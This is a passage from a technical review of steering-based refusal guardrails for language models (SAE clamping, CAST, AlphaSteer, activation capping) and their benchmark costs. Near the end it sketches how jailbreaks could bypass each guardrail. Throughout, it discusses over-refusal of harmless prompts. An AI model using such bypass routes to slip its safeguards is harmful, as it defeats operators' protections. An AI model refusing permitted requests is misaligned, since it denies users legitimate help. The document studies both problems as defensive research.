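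PAIR is an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's answers. With feature 22373 clamped at 4, PAIR still succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 91% without steering. Reducing its success rate to 10% required a clamp of 12, at which Phi-3 Mini gets most grade-school arithmetic wrong.

### Why the scores fell

The steered model scored lower because it gave wrong answers, not because it refused to answer. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among its benchmark answers, and accuracy fell in every category of MMLU, including mathematics. For example, when told that a building has 15 floors of 8 apartments and is three-quarters occupied, the model said that 270 apartments were empty, when the correct number is 30.

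The steered model also chose answer C on MMLU far more often than any other letter, so part of the drop in its score may come from a bias in how it answers rather than a loss of knowledge. That bias cannot explain the larger drop on GSM8K, which is not multiple choice.

The damage comes from the clamp, not from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. When the model ran on the reconstruction with no feature clamped, it scored 66.5% on MMLU and 85.7% on GSM8K, both within about 3 points of the original model's scores.

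To test whether the problem was specific to refusal, O'Brien and colleagues amplified feature 216, which had also been active in the Molotov refusal but relates to philosophy. The model began to bring up philosophers whatever the question. Asked how to end an unwanted mobile subscription, it discussed Kant, and it credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Its benchmark scores also fell, in some cases further than with the refusal feature. The comparison is reasonably fair because all the directions in this SAE's dictionary have the same length, so clamping either feature to the same value moves the activation about equally far.

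Clamping the philosophy feature also harmed capability, which suggests that the damage comes from the method, a large constant push on every token, rather than from competition between safety and capability inside the model. But this is only one control feature. Clamping a few hundred random features and running MMLU on each would show how much damage any push of that size does.

O'Brien and colleagues do not offer a mechanism. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, gives a simple approximation that suggests one. Let u be the activation of some other feature in a later layer. A push of size α along d changes it by roughly

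Δu ≈ α (∇u · d)

where ∇u is the list of slopes showing how u responds to each number in h. Every later feature whose slopes are not perpendicular to d moves, and a bigger push moves it further. A model that packs tens of thousands of features into 3,072 dimensions cannot make them all perpendicular, so some spillover is inevitable. The approximation holds only for small pushes, and a clamp of 12 may well do worse things than it predicts.

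Duan also tested whether the side effects of steering a feature can be predicted in advance. For 300 features in each of four models, statistics such as the crowding around a feature's direction partly predicted how much steering it would disturb other features. The best predictor differed between models, though, and Duan measured disturbance in other features, which may not lower benchmark scores.

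There is also some evidence that feature 22373 responds to more than refusals. In one experiment, O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the feature's raw encoder value instead of replacing it, as clamping does. Multiplying by 100 left MMLU and GSM8K scores almost unchanged, but multiplying by 500 reduced MMLU to 1.8%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Multiplying zero would have changed nothing, so the feature's value on those questions was evidently tiny but not zero.

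### The same experiment on Llama 3.1 8B

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B, again with an SAE at layer six, and found two usable features. These are the results for feature 28305, which did less damage than the other at similar refusal rates:

| Clamp | Harmful WildGuard prompts refused | Harmless WildGuard prompts refused | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
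|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 3.1% | 8.0% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| 1.5 | 72.8% | 6.9% | 5.6% | 65.6% | 81.4% |
| 2.5 | 80.0% | 11.9% | 8.0% | 59.1% | 60.7% |
| 3.0 | 82.2% | 16.2% | 9.6% | 53.1% | 7.1% |
| 4.0 | 84.5% | 25.0% | 15.2% | 40.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's main table has a misprint that makes the over-refusal look much worse. For the share of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama refused at a clamp of 2.5, it lists 60.65%, which is the GSM8K score from the same row. The full results in the appendix give 8.00%, the same as with no steering. On WildGuard, though, the share of harmless prompts refused nearly quadrupled.

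Llama's capability declines unevenly as the clamp increases. At 1.5, the model refused 13 points more of the harmful prompts and lost only about 2 points on MMLU, which might be an acceptable trade-off. But between 2.5 and 3.0, GSM8K fell from 61% to 7% while MMLU fell by just 6 points. An operator who tuned the clamp on MMLU alone could choose a setting at which the model fails almost all GSM8K problems. Raj's steered models also lost more on GSM8K than on multiple-choice tests, probably because a worked solution needs many correct tokens in a row, so small disturbances to each one add up.

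Training seems to offer a better trade-off between safety and capability than clamping at these strengths. Clamping the feature at 2.5 lowered scores by 9 points on MMLU and 18 on GSM8K, and the model still answered a fifth of the harmful prompts. The circuit breakers that Zou and colleagues trained into Llama 3 8B removed about nine in ten harmful answers and lowered scores on six benchmarks by an average of half a point, although later attacks got past them. The two studies used different prompts and attacks, so their figures are not strictly comparable.

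### Steering only the prompts that a classifier flags

A constant clamp worsens the model's performance on harmless prompts without any benefit, since those prompts shouldn't be refused. In an appendix, O'Brien and colleagues instead tried clamping feature 22373 to 12 only when the WildGuard classifier labelled a prompt unsafe. All other prompts bypassed the SAE.

| Phi-3 Mini | Harmful WildGuard prompts refused | Harmless WildGuard prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
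|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Always steered | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Steered when flagged | 85.9% | 9.1% | 66.2% | 84.7% |

This removed nearly all of the capability loss and kept about three-quarters of the gain in refusals. The rest of the gain disappeared because the classifier missed some harmful prompts.

The contribution of the steering itself is less clear. Simply refusing every prompt the classifier flags would stop at least as many harmful requests. Steering can do better only on harmless prompts flagged by mistake, because the steered model still answers some of them. The classifier is also a seven-billion-parameter model, larger than the one it guards. The test conditions favoured the classifier, because the WildGuard team built both it and the test prompts, and the same classifier labelled which answers were refusals.

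### Evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) had found a similar pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The company steered 29 features related to social bias or political views, at strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU and a set of biomedical questions stayed fairly stable between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that the same range applied to all 29 features.

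Within those limits, steering with a feature for considering multiple perspectives lowered scores for several kinds of social bias without reducing accuracy on the bias test. But the effects of steering often spread to other subjects. Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the model's measured gender bias by 10% and its age bias by 13%. Steering with a feature for anti-abortion views changed the model's answers about immigration by 21.6%, while the immigration feature changed them by only 3.9%. Anthropic had picked features by the kind of text that activated them, and concluded that this does not reliably predict what amplifying a feature will do.

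In practice, a guardrail needs a steering strength that is high enough to be useful without harming the model's capabilities. Some of Anthropic's bias features had such a strength, and Llama's feature 28305 perhaps did too, at 1.5. Phi-3 Mini's feature 22373 did not, at least for refusing single harmful prompts. O'Brien and colleagues report that the model's answers mostly began to change at clamps above 10, and at 10 the model had already lost a seventh of its MMLU score.

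### Choosing better features

O'Brien and colleagues searched a single refusal for features and chose the most aggressive one, so a more careful choice might do less damage. Their data hint at this. With feature 20528 set to 12, Phi-3 Mini refused 79.1% of harmful WildGuard prompts and 19.5% of harmless ones, and its GSM8K score fell by only 6 points, though its MMLU score fell by 11.

Bhargav and Zhu (2025), in *Feature-Guided SAE Steering for Refusal-Rate Control using Contrasting Prompts*, searched more systematically. They ran Llama 3 8B on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and scored all 65,536 features of an SAE at layer 25:

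score = 1.0 × difference in activation + 0.5 × consistency across pairs

They scaled each term to lie between 0 and 1. They suppressed high-scoring features that were more active on harmful prompts and amplified those that were more active on harmless prompts. They then measured refusals on AIR-Bench, a set of prompts based on government and company policies, and general usefulness on AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a reference model's.

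Two of the features Bhargav and Zhu tested showed the familiar trade-off between refusal and usefulness. With the unsteered model at 100 on each measure, amplifying feature 9000 raised the refusal score to 108.8 and lowered usefulness to 83.7. Suppressing feature 43692 gave 109.8 and 74.1. The top-scoring feature, 35831, seemed to avoid this trade-off, with a reported 18.9% gain in safety and 11.1% gain in usefulness. But the two gains come from different steering strengths, so they do not establish that any single setting delivers both. AlpacaEval is also a poor test of arithmetic or factual recall, the abilities that Phi-3 Mini lost. The result is promising, but challenging O'Brien and colleagues' finding would require MMLU and GSM8K scores at one fixed strength.

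### Tests from 2026

The closest thing to a replication had a similar result. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) added refusals to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, in two ways. Amplifying SAE features lowered scores by 19 points on GSM8K and 6 on MMLU. Steering along an ordinary refusal direction, computed from the average difference between activations, lowered them by only 3 and 1. So amplifying SAE features, which are meant to isolate concepts, harmed unrelated abilities more than the cruder method did.

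By contrast, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports a clearly better balance of safety and usefulness than ordinary steering with average differences, across four models and twelve attacks. Its method compares a model's activations on the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak, then steers the features that differ. The disagreement suggests that the choice of features matters more than whether an engineer uses an SAE. The paper also compared 13 SAEs at one layer and found that neither sparsity nor accurate reconstruction reliably predicted how well steering worked. O'Brien and colleagues had picked their layer for its low reconstruction loss, which may have been the wrong criterion.

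Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, tried amplifying refusal features on harder prompts, in which a harmful request is disguised as a plausible job. In one set of results, 65.0% of the answers were still harmful, only 2.3% were refusals, and 19.0% were broken text. Measuring safety only by the share of harmful answers would count the broken text as a success for the guardrail. However, this was a severe test because the models were base versions of Qwen3.5, which have not had the usual training as assistants and so may have little refusal behaviour to amplify. Ding and colleagues got better results by also suppressing the features that supported the harmful answer.

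A larger dictionary might help as well. O'Brien and colleagues chose a small one to make the search easier, but larger SAEs tend to divide concepts more finely, so one might contain a refusal feature that overlaps less with arithmetic. Steering with Anthropic's dictionary of millions of features still affected unrelated subjects, but the company did not test refusal or compare dictionaries of different sizes. An experiment could test this directly by amplifying refusal in one large model, using dictionaries of increasing size, and comparing GSM8K scores at the same refusal rate.

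## Steering only some inputs: conditional steering, AlphaSteer and activation capping

A constant push towards refusal does most of its damage on prompts that the model should answer. O'Brien and colleagues avoided much of that damage by steering only the prompts that a text classifier flagged, but the classifier was larger than the model it guarded. Other methods test the guarded model's own activations, which takes almost no extra computation. They differ in how the size of the push depends on the activation, and this largely determines which harmless prompts get worse responses.

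### A condition vector as a switch

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use two vectors in a method they call conditional activation steering, or CAST. The behaviour vector v pushes the model towards refusal, as in ordinary steering. The condition vector c stands for a kind of prompt, such as harmful requests. CAST adds v only if the activation h passes a test against c:

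h' = h + αv if s(h) > θ

h' = h otherwise

Here s(h) is the cosine between h and its projection onto c, which equals the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. In practice, Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through a tanh function, which compresses large values. Once the test succeeds, CAST keeps adding v for the rest of the answer.

To build c, they used a language model to write 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 categories of harm, and paired each one with a harmless instruction from Alpaca, a public set of everyday requests. They averaged the guarded model's activations over each prompt and took the direction along which these averages varied most. They built v the same way from 10,000 pairs of openings, one refusing ("Sorry I can't") and one complying ("Sure! Let me"). An automatic search then chose the layer, the threshold θ and whether to steer above or below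 it, to best separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. For Hermes 2 Pro, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, it chose layer 7 and a rule that steers when s(h) is below 0.048, which means that the harmful prompts were the ones whose activations lay almost perpendicular to c.

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 new harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and 500 new Alpaca instructions. The table compares three steered models with two Llama models whose developer had trained them to refuse:

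| Model | Harmful refused, no steering | Harmful refused, CAST | Harmless refused, no steering | Harmless refused, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 76.2% | – | 2.0% | – |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 88.4% | – | 3.0% | – |

CAST brought the three models up to the level of the Llama models but caused 4 to 11 extra refusals per 500 harmless prompts. The test was easy, because the harmless prompts came from the same dataset as those used to compute c, and few everyday instructions resemble a harmful request. The search for θ also used a set in which half the prompts were harmful, so an operator would need a stricter threshold for real traffic.

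The condition test is in effect a simple probe, so an operator who only wants refusals could block any input it flags, as with O'Brien and colleagues' classifier. Steering is more useful when the operator wants something other than a refusal. For example, subtracting v stops the model from refusing requests about a chosen subject.

Lee and colleagues also built condition vectors for five subjects, including hate speech, legal opinions and health advice, and combined them into rules such as "refuse if the prompt is about hate speech or asks for a legal opinion". Reversing the inequality makes a model refuse prompts on every subject except one, which might suit a health assistant. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, because hate speech is less similar in meaning to the other subjects. Rules that removed some refusals while adding others tended to interfere with each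 other.

### AlphaSteer: computing the push from the activation

With CAST, a harmless prompt on the wrong side of the threshold gets the full push. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, do away with the threshold. They multiply the activation by a matrix Δ to get the push:

h' = h + λΔh

The number λ sets the overall strength. Sheng and colleagues want Δh to be zero for harmless prompts and equal to a refusal direction r for harmful ones. They compute r as the average activation on prompts the model refuses minus the average on prompts it answers.

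They deal with harmless prompts first. Let the columns of a matrix H be the activations of many harmless prompts, each taken at the prompt's last token. Then ΔH must be zero, which means that every row of Δ must be perpendicular to every one of these activations. The vectors that meet this condition make up the null space of H. To find it, Sheng and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of HHᵀ, a set of perpendicular directions of length one. The eigenvalue of a direction u is

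uᵀHHᵀu = Σ (u · hᵢ)²

where hᵢ is the activation of the i-th harmless prompt. This adds up how far the harmless activations extend along u. If the total is zero, none of them has any component in that direction. Putting all the directions with zero eigenvalues into a matrix Û gives a projection

P = ÛÛᵀ

that keeps the part of an activation in the unused directions and deletes the rest. Since PH = 0, any matrix of the form Δ = WP satisfies ΔH = WPH = 0, whatever W is.

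In practice, a large sample of prompts leaves few directions completely unused. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the smallest p% of eigenvalues as zero, so even the sampled harmless prompts are steered slightly.

The choice of W is still open, and they use it to produce refusals. Let the columns of M be the activations of harmful prompts, and let R contain one copy of r for each of them. They choose the W that minimises

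‖WPM − R‖² + κ‖WP‖²

The first term is the error in reproducing r, and the second keeps the matrix small so that it does not overfit the examples. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

W(PMMᵀPᵀ + κPPᵀ) = RMᵀPᵀ

and so

W = RMᵀPᵀ(PMMᵀPᵀ + κPPᵀ)⁺

The symbol ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse because P removes some directions. The fit takes one calculation per layer, with no iterative training. Some methods that change a model's weights apply a similar projection to the training updates.

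### The guarantee in two dimensions

Suppose that activations have only two numbers, and that the sampled harmless prompts have activations (1, 0), (3, 0) and (4, 0). All of them lie on the first axis, so the eigenvalues are 1 + 9 + 16 = 26 for the first axis and 0 for the second. P deletes the first number and keeps the second. If the only harmful example is (3, 2) and κ is negligible, the fit has to turn a second number of 2 into r, which gives

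Δh = (h₂ / 2) r

where h₂ is the second number in h. The table compares this push, at λ = 1, with a CAST switch that uses the second axis as c and a threshold of 0.3:

| Activation | Kind of prompt | AlphaSteer's push | s(h) | CAST's push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | Harmless, like the sample | None | 0 | None |
| (3, 0.2) | Harmless, slightly unusual | 0.1r | 0.07 | None |
| (3, 1) | Harmless, very unusual | 0.5r | 0.32 | Full |
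| (3, 2) | Harmful | r | 0.55 | Full |

The proof that ΔH = 0 covers every point on the first axis, including (3, 0), but not (3, 0.2), which gets a tenth of the full push because it differs slightly from everything in the sample. If the sample consists of everyday chat, the guarantee might not cover organic chemistry, long computer programs or prompts in an unusual format. A tenth of the full push may do little harm, but AlphaSteer has no cut-off below which it applies no push.

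A linear rule can also push the wrong way. An activation of (3, −2) would get −r, which makes a refusal less likely.

### AlphaSteer's results, and a suspicious baseline

Sheng and colleagues tested three open models with seven kinds of jailbreak, each applied to 100 harmful questions. The jailbreaks included GCG, PAIR, role play, requests in cipher and requests hidden inside coding or writing tasks. GPT-4o judged whether each attack had failed. They measured usefulness as the average of four scores: the share of harmless XSTest prompts answered, the win rate on AlpacaEval (where 50% means level with the unsteered model), and accuracy on MATH500 and GSM8K.

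| | Llama 3.1 8B: attacks stopped | Usefulness | Qwen2.5 7B: attacks stopped | Usefulness | Gemma 2 9B: attacks stopped | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.0% | 67.1 | 20.6% | 77.6 | 24.7% | 63.8 |
| Constant refusal vector | 100% | 29.1 | 100% | 19.7 | 99.4% | 2.4 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 76.9% | 64.0 | 47.1% | 63.9 | 43.9% | 53.4 |
| Surgical | 82.8% | 59.3 | 80.3% | 53.5 | 42.1% | 59.2 |
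| Circuit breakers | 84.4% | 43.6 | 86.6% | 33.9 | 70.1% | 58.4 |
| CAST | 80.6% | 30.2 | 67.3% | 30.1 | 73.0% | 25.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 67.3 | 97.3% | 75.9 | 98.2% | 62.4 |

Jailbreak Antidote and Surgical refine the refusal direction to reduce mistaken refusals, but still add it on every prompt. AlphaSteer stopped more attacks than any method except the constant vector, and usefulness fell by less than 2 points on Qwen and Gemma and not at all on Llama. GSM8K accuracy rose from 81% to 84% on Llama, fell from 96% to 95% on Qwen, and stayed at 79% on Gemma. All the mathematics scores are whole percentages, which suggests that each test had only 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. The share of harmless XSTest prompts that the models answered fell by 1 to 3 points. AlphaSteer did worst against cipher attacks on Llama, where it stopped 63%, though the unsteered model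 stopped none.

CAST scored zero on both mathematics tests with all three models. Sheng and colleagues explain that its condition test misclassified the problems as malicious prompts, so the model refused them. This could well happen if few of the harmless prompts used to compute c were about mathematics. But a competent operator would notice that the model refuses all arithmetic and adjust the threshold. Circuit breakers cut Llama's GSM8K score from 81% to 48% in the table, whereas Zou and colleagues, who introduced the method, found no loss on a slightly older Llama model. Sheng and colleagues may have tuned the competing methods less carefully than AlphaSteer.

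### Tests by other researchers

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, ran a more neutral comparison, as they had no method of their own to promote and tuned every method on the same validation data. For each of four models, they collected 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered, and generated 29 variations of each. Nineteen of these were still harmful, such as paraphrases and translations. The other ten were harmless but kept either the original's structure or its dangerous words. For example, a request for ways to silence a pistol with household materials might become a request for ways to silence a squeaky door, or a question about how the law treats silencers.

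| | Harmful refused: no steering | CAST | AlphaSteer | Similar harmless answered: no steering | CAST | AlphaSteer | MMLU change: CAST | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.1% | 82.5% | 92.5% | 98.6% | 82.4% | 94.2% | −3.4 | −4.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2% | 67.5% | 73.2% | 99.2% | 91.4% | 95.8% | −1.2 | −10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% | 81.5% | 87.7% | 97.1% | 70.8% | 73.8% | −0.1 | −2.5 |
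| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 58.5% | 65.8% | 98.8% | 76.8% | 94.8% | −0.5 | −10.2 |

CAST and AlphaSteer were both far more selective than constant steering, under which the models answered 28% to 67% of the harmless prompts and lost 6 to 22 points on MMLU. On all four models, AlphaSteer refused more of the harmful prompts than CAST and answered more of the harmless prompts that resembled them. But it also lowered MMLU scores more than CAST did on every model, and on two of them the score fell by about 10 points.

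The toy example suggests why. CAST leaves an MMLU question alone unless its switch turns on, whereas AlphaSteer adds at least a small push to nearly every input. Canesse and colleagues presented each MMLU question after five worked examples, so these prompts probably look very different from the ones AlphaSteer used as its harmless sample. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has measured the pushes on MMLU to confirm it.

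CAST's mistakes were mostly on harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. On Llama, the model's MMLU score barely changed, but the share of these prompts it answered fell by 26 points. AlphaSteer's mistakes on Llama came mostly from prompts structured like harmful requests, and much less often from prompts containing dangerous words. It may therefore have learned the format of the harmful examples as well as their content.

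Canesse and colleagues also tested AdaSteer, which scales the strength of steering according to a measure of how harmful the prompt looks. It did best on Gemma, which refused 87.6% of the harmful prompts and answered 86.7% of the harmless ones. On Mistral, though, the MMLU score fell by 12 points. No method was best in every case, and Canesse and colleagues note that all of them are sensitive to their settings.

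*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) also reimplemented AlphaSteer and measured MMLU accuracy on three models. It reports that AlphaSteer lowered accuracy most on Qwen2.5 7B, where Sheng and colleagues had found hardly any loss. The paper proposes a competing method, which sets a separate steering strength for each token, so its comparison deserves the same suspicion as AlphaSteer's own comparison with CAST. Still, two groups have now found that AlphaSteer lowers accuracy on MMLU, which was not among the four tests Sheng and colleagues used to measure usefulness.

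### Finding the Assistant Axis

CAST and AlphaSteer both start from examples of harmful prompts. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) start instead from the character that a chat model plays. Developers train the model to answer as a helpful assistant, but a prompt can make it play another character, such as a hacker or an extremist, who is willing to help with things that the assistant would refuse. The researchers look for the direction in activation space that separates the assistant from other characters.

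Lu and colleagues wrote prompts for 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost. They gave each role five different instructions and 240 questions, and so collected 1,200 answers per role from each of three models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Another model judged which answers were fully in character, and Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over those answers to get one vector per role. They also collected answers to the same questions from the model in its normal state. The Assistant Axis is

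v = average activation in the normal state − average of the role vectors

computed separately at each layer. Roles such as consultant and evaluator lie towards the assistant end, and bards and ghosts towards the other. As a check, they looked for the direction along which the role vectors differ most, without using the normal state at all. It came out similar to the axis in all three models.

Models also moved along the axis without any jailbreak. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the assistant end when discussing coding but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The further Qwen drifted in its first answer, the more likely it was to comply with a harmful request in its next. The role also mattered. The demon role led to more harmful answers than the angel role, even though both lie about equally far from the assistant.

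### Capping the activations

Lu and colleagues could reduce harmful answers by pushing every activation towards the assistant end, but Anthropic warns in its summary of the work that constant steering risks hurting capability. Their alternative, activation capping, sets a floor τ under the activation's position on the axis:

h' = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v has length one, and the dot product ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h extends along v. If the floor is 8 and ⟨h, v⟩ is 10, the minimum is zero and h doesn't change. If ⟨h, v⟩ is 5, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v, just enough to raise ⟨h, v⟩ to 8.

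To set τ, Lu and colleagues measured positions along the axis in 912,000 answers, some given in the model's normal state and others while it played a character. They tried floors at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and capability. Capping one layer was not enough, and the best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80.

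Capping probably alters more harmless answers than Anthropic suggests when it describes the method as a light touch that acts only when activations leave their normal range. The cap sets a floor at the 25th percentile, which Lu and colleagues report is roughly where the average normal answer lies. A floor there must change the activations of many ordinary tokens that fall slightly below it, though these changes would be small.

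### What capping did to jailbreaks and capability

The safety test used 1,100 jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a harmful persona, covering 44 categories of harm. Without steering, between 65% and 89% of them worked, depending on the model. When Lu and colleagues asked the same questions without the persona, at most 4.5% of the answers were harmful. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's summary says roughly 50%. The reduction is relative, so a 60% cut would leave about 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks working.

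To measure capability, they used four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Ability | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 |
| MMLU Pro | General knowledge | 1,400 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 1,000 |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 171 |

They included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might weaken a model's social skills. They report no loss of performance at the best settings, and some settings slightly improved some scores. Including GSM8K makes this more convincing, since steered models have often failed on that benchmark.

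However, Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor by comparing results on these same benchmarks and jailbreaks, which tends to make the chosen setting look better than it is. New tests would show how much better, as they did for Raj's steered models. Scores also varied with the software used to run the models. In a related experiment, they were consistently 2% to 3% lower with vLLM, a faster serving program.

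None of the four benchmarks covers fiction or role play, where a capped model seems most likely to get worse. Users often want a model to leave its assistant persona, and Lu and colleagues found that requests for a particular author's voice moved activations away from the assistant end. Capping still allows some role play. In one conversation, a capped Qwen played an information broker for insider traders, but it suggested legal alternatives or refused when the user asked for illegal help.

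Capping can thus change an answer without turning it into a refusal. In another conversation, a simulated user in distress told Llama that they wanted to leave the world behind, and the uncapped model encouraged them. The capped model responded to the signs of distress and suggested that the user contact other people. These are single conversations, though, and Lu and colleagues do not claim that the capped answers were the best possible.

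### A floor calibrated in English

Lu and colleagues built the axis and its floor from English text. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the procedure on Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages, with fewer roles and questions. The axes' cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. Two separate runs in English produced axes with a cosine similarity of 0.97.

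The floor transferred to other languages less well than the direction did. The model's average activation in its normal state was above the English floor in English but below it in the other 30 languages, and it was generally furthest below in the languages with the least text on the web. A cap calibrated in English would therefore steer ordinary answers in every other language. For a user writing in Swahili, it would steer almost constantly, at many layers at once.

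Yoo and colleagues measured only where the activations lay and did not run a capped model on benchmarks, so nobody yet knows how much worse its answers would be. They tested ordinary steering in nine languages against a jailbreak that asks the model to play an amoral character. Steering activations towards the assistant end of the axis reduced clearly harmful help from 51% to 23%. Using each language's own axis instead of the English one changed the result by only about 2 points. If capping behaves the same way, an operator might keep the English axis and set a separate floor for each language. GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts, and no human checked the translations.

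### How each gate fails

If CAST triggers by mistake, it steers the rest of the answer at full strength, and if it fails to trigger when it should, the model's own training is the only safeguard. But because CAST either triggers or doesn't, an operator can log the triggers, count them and read the prompts that caused them.

AlphaSteer has no such event, because nearly every prompt gets some push, and its mistakes are spread over many prompts. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* also argues that AlphaSteer is hard to inspect, because the push depends on three linked calculations instead of one visible switch. An operator could still record the length of Δh on live traffic. Sheng and colleagues found that it was much shorter for harmless prompts than for malicious ones, so long pushes for a group of harmless users would suggest that the original sample had left them out.

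The cap's mistakes depend on the normal range of activations, which varies with the language and probably with the kind of writing. An operator can check for this by counting how many tokens fall below the floor for each group of users. If most Portuguese tokens fall below it but few English ones do, the floor is wrong for Portuguese.

Each method would also require a different attack. An attacker could bypass CAST with a wording that keeps s(h) on the safe side of the threshold, since the guardrail then does nothing. Bypassing AlphaSteer takes a harmful request whose activations stay mostly within the directions that harmless prompts use. The cipher attacks that got past it on Llama may have done this without being designed to. Activation capping is the easiest to avoid because it acts only when the model drifts away from its assistant persona, so a jailbreak that leaves that persona in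 place might not trigger it.

Little is known about how well these methods work on reasoning models. Sheng and colleagues did not test any, and Lu and colleagues switched off Qwen's reasoning mode. Small disturbances would have more chance to add up over the long chains of thought that these models write.

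## Steering against over-refusal, and what general benchmarks miss

Engineers can also use steering to stop a model from refusing harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The usual capability benchmarks are not enough to show that this steering did no damage, because they do not test whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

### One feature that reduces over-refusal

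Deng, Nie and colleagues, in *Single Feature Tips the Balance*, a paper from a workshop at the 2025 ICML conference, report that steering with a single SAE feature can be enough. They added the directions of individual SAE features to a model's activations, then measured how often the model gave harmful answers and how often it refused harmless requests. They sorted the features into three groups:

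- "harmful compliance" features, which led to the most harmful answers
- "refusal triggers", which led to high rates of over-refusal
- "safe compliance" features, which kept both rates low

In Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal triggers were related to politics, blame and other sensitive subjects, while the safe compliance features were related to sentence structure, which has no obvious connection to safety. Deng and colleagues report that steering with safe compliance features reduced over-refusal without reducing safety or general ability, and that it worked better than earlier methods that used ordinary directions.

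The result still needs confirming on prompts that were not used in the search. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) argues that no single direction can capture over-refusal across different tasks. If so, a feature that works on one benchmark might do little on another. Researchers have also found that steering along concepts unrelated to refusal can weaken refusal.

### Three kinds of specificity

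Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, call steering specific if it changes only the behaviour that the engineer meant to change. They distinguish three kinds of specificity:

- General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic.
- Control specificity means that it keeps closely related behaviour that ought to stay the same. When the aim is to reduce over-refusal, this is the refusal of plainly harmful requests.
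- Robust specificity means that it keeps this related behaviour under distribution shift, for example when a jailbreak disguises the harmful request.

They measure each one as the steered model's score minus the original model's. They reviewed 12 earlier papers on steering, of which eight tested some form of general specificity, two tested control specificity at least partly, and none tested robust specificity.

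### Five ways to reduce over-refusal

Goyal and Daumé compared five steering methods on four open models with between two and eight billion parameters. Four of the methods add a vector to the activation, and differ in how they find it:

- DiffMean takes the average activation on desired answers minus the average on mistaken refusals.
- LinearProbe trains a probe to tell the two apart and uses the probe's weights as the vector.
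- SSV (supervised steering vector) learns the vector that makes the desired answers most probable.
- ReFT-r1 combines the aims of LinearProbe and SSV, and scales the push to the activation.

PartialOR comes from Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*. It removes a direction instead of adding one. It starts with two vectors:

false-refusal vector a = average on harmless prompts that sound harmful − average on ordinary prompts

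true-refusal vector b = average on harmful prompts − average on ordinary prompts

With b scaled to length one, it subtracts some or all of the overlap between them, then deletes what remains from the activation:

w = a − λ(a · b)b

h' = h − (w · h)w

In the second formula, w also has length one. If λ is 1, w is perpendicular to b, so deleting w leaves the activation's position along the true-refusal direction unchanged.

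To give the other four methods similar protection, Goyal and Daumé included refusals of harmful requests among the desired answers. They used 256 training examples and applied each method at one layer and one token position. They then chose the strength and position that maximized the share of harmless but harmful-sounding prompts answered minus the share of harmful prompts answered.

The robustness test used 2,500 prompts, made by putting each of 25 published jailbreak prompts in front of each of 100 harmful requests. Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that detects harmful text, scored the answers. In the tables below, a safety score of 100 means it detected no harm. PHTest and the hard part of OR-Bench both consist of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, but only PHTest supplied training examples.

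| Llama 3.1 8B | PHTest answered | OR-Bench answered | MMLU | GSM8K | Safety, plain requests | Safety, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 84% | 43% | 55% | 45% | 97 | 55 |
| DiffMean | 92% | 58% | 48% | 50% | 93 | 27 |
| LinearProbe | 94% | 75% | 55% | 47% | 87 | 25 |
| SSV | 88% | 22% | 47% | 48% | 98 | 36 |
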